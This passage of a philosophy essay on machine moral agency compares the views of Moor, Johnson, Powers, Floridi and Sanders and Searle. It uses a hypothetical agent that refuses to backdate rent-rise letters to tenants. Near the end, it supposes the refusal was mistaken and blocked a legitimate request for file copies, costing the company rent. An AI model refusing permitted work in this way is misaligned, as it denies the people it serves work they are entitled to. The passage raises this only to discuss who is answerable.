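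The advantage is that people can ask whether software does good or harm without waiting for a theory of mind. But the conditions are so broad that a population of flu viruses meets them. It responds to its surroundings, changes by itself and adapts, and it harms people. Calling it a moral agent would add nothing to calling it dangerous. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the separate question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so independent that its designer was no longer responsible for it. If so, and if the program can be a moral agent without being responsible, then perhaps nobody is responsible.

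Johnson took her five conditions from earlier work with Thomas Powers, but Powers thinks a future computer could meet them. In his view, the computer would have to act for reasons of its own, which means having intentional states that weren't just its programmers' meanings. He doesn't lower the standard, as Floridi and Sanders do, or say only that it is useful to treat computers as having beliefs. He compares such a computer with a child, who gets her genes from her parents and her early lessons from other people, but still grows up to have her own reasons for acting.

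This removes an objection without showing that a computer can have reasons of its own, as did the comparison between the greenhouse network and a sheepdog. Powers can think of no evidence anyone could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it, but Searle could ask for evidence that they do mean something to it. Powers also argues that intentional states don't require consciousness, because a book has contents and isn't conscious. Searle would agree about the book but say that its contents are derived, and Powers needs a computer's contents to be underived.

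Powers doesn't think people would owe such a computer anything. He separates moral agents, whose actions people can judge, from moral patients, whom it is wrong to harm. A small child, for example, is a patient but not yet an agent. He thinks a computer could be an agent without being a patient if it acted for reasons but couldn't suffer.

### An agent that refuses

Moor mentions Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who obeys human orders but can't kill a person even when ordered to. Present software also refuses instructions, though less dramatically. Suppose a letting company uses an agent, a language model with access to its records and email, to write to its tenants. In June the company forgets to tell them about a rent rise. In July a manager instructs the agent to send letters announcing the rise and date them 1 June. The agent refuses because the false date would cheat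 the tenants out of a month's notice, and it offers to send the letters with the real date.

A much simpler program could also have stopped him. The company might have installed a filter that blocks any outgoing letter with a past date, which would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme. If a tenant who lost her copy of an old letter asks for another, the filter blocks it because of its date, while an agent that evaluates whether the letter would deceive anyone sends it. An agent that handles many such variations sensibly, including ones its developers never thought of, is a good candidate for an explicit ethical agent. Moor says the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree.

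Applied to this case, the five views give different answers about who refused.

| View | Did the agent itself refuse? | Does this depend on its having intentionality of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Moor | Yes, as an explicit ethical agent | No |
| Wandmacher | Only if it is a full moral agent | Yes |
| Johnson | Not alone, but as part of what its designers and users did | Yes, and on an intending to act |
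| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No |
| Powers | Yes, if its reasons were its own | Yes |

They differ much less over who is answerable. Suppose the agent was wrong to refuse. The letters really did go out on 1 June, the manager only wanted copies for the file, and the refusal cost the company a month of higher rent. No one would fine the agent, and Moor would have people repair it. Johnson would look at the developer who trained it to refuse and the company that gave it the job. Floridi and Sanders could call the refusal the agent's own, but since they don't require their agents to be responsible, they would also have to look for responsibility elsewhere. And if the agent had obeyed the original instruction, the manager couldn't have defended himself by saying that the software wrote the letters.

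Lawmakers and courts have to answer such questions whatever philosophers decide. Czyszczoń (2025) considers whether Moor's four categories are still useful for regulation, given the European Union's AI Act and liability rules. The Act places duties on the organisations that provide and use AI systems, not on the systems themselves. A regulator may still care whether the company installed a filter or an agent that weighs principles, because an inspector can read a filter's rule but has to test the agent on many cases.

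Original intentionality matters more when people ask why the agent refused. A human clerk might refuse because she didn't want to cheat anyone, or because she disliked the manager. Her colleagues would admire her in the first case, especially if she risked her job. If the agent's internal states were about the tenants only in the way that a page is about them, it had no such reason, and any thanks should go to the people who trained it. Experiments on those states might help the company predict what the agent will do next, but they wouldn't convince Searle that any of the states was about the tenants.

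Even original intentionality wouldn't be enough to make an agent deserve praise or blame. A sheepdog may well have thoughts of its own about sheep, but nobody holds it morally responsible for frightening one. The clerk is responsible partly because she understands what she owes other people and could have done otherwise. An agent with real beliefs about the tenants might still, like the dog, not be morally responsible for what it does.

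The manager can decide whether to send the letters without first deciding whether the agent believes what they say. He can check the calendar to see that the date is false, and he can work out how the letters would harm the tenants.
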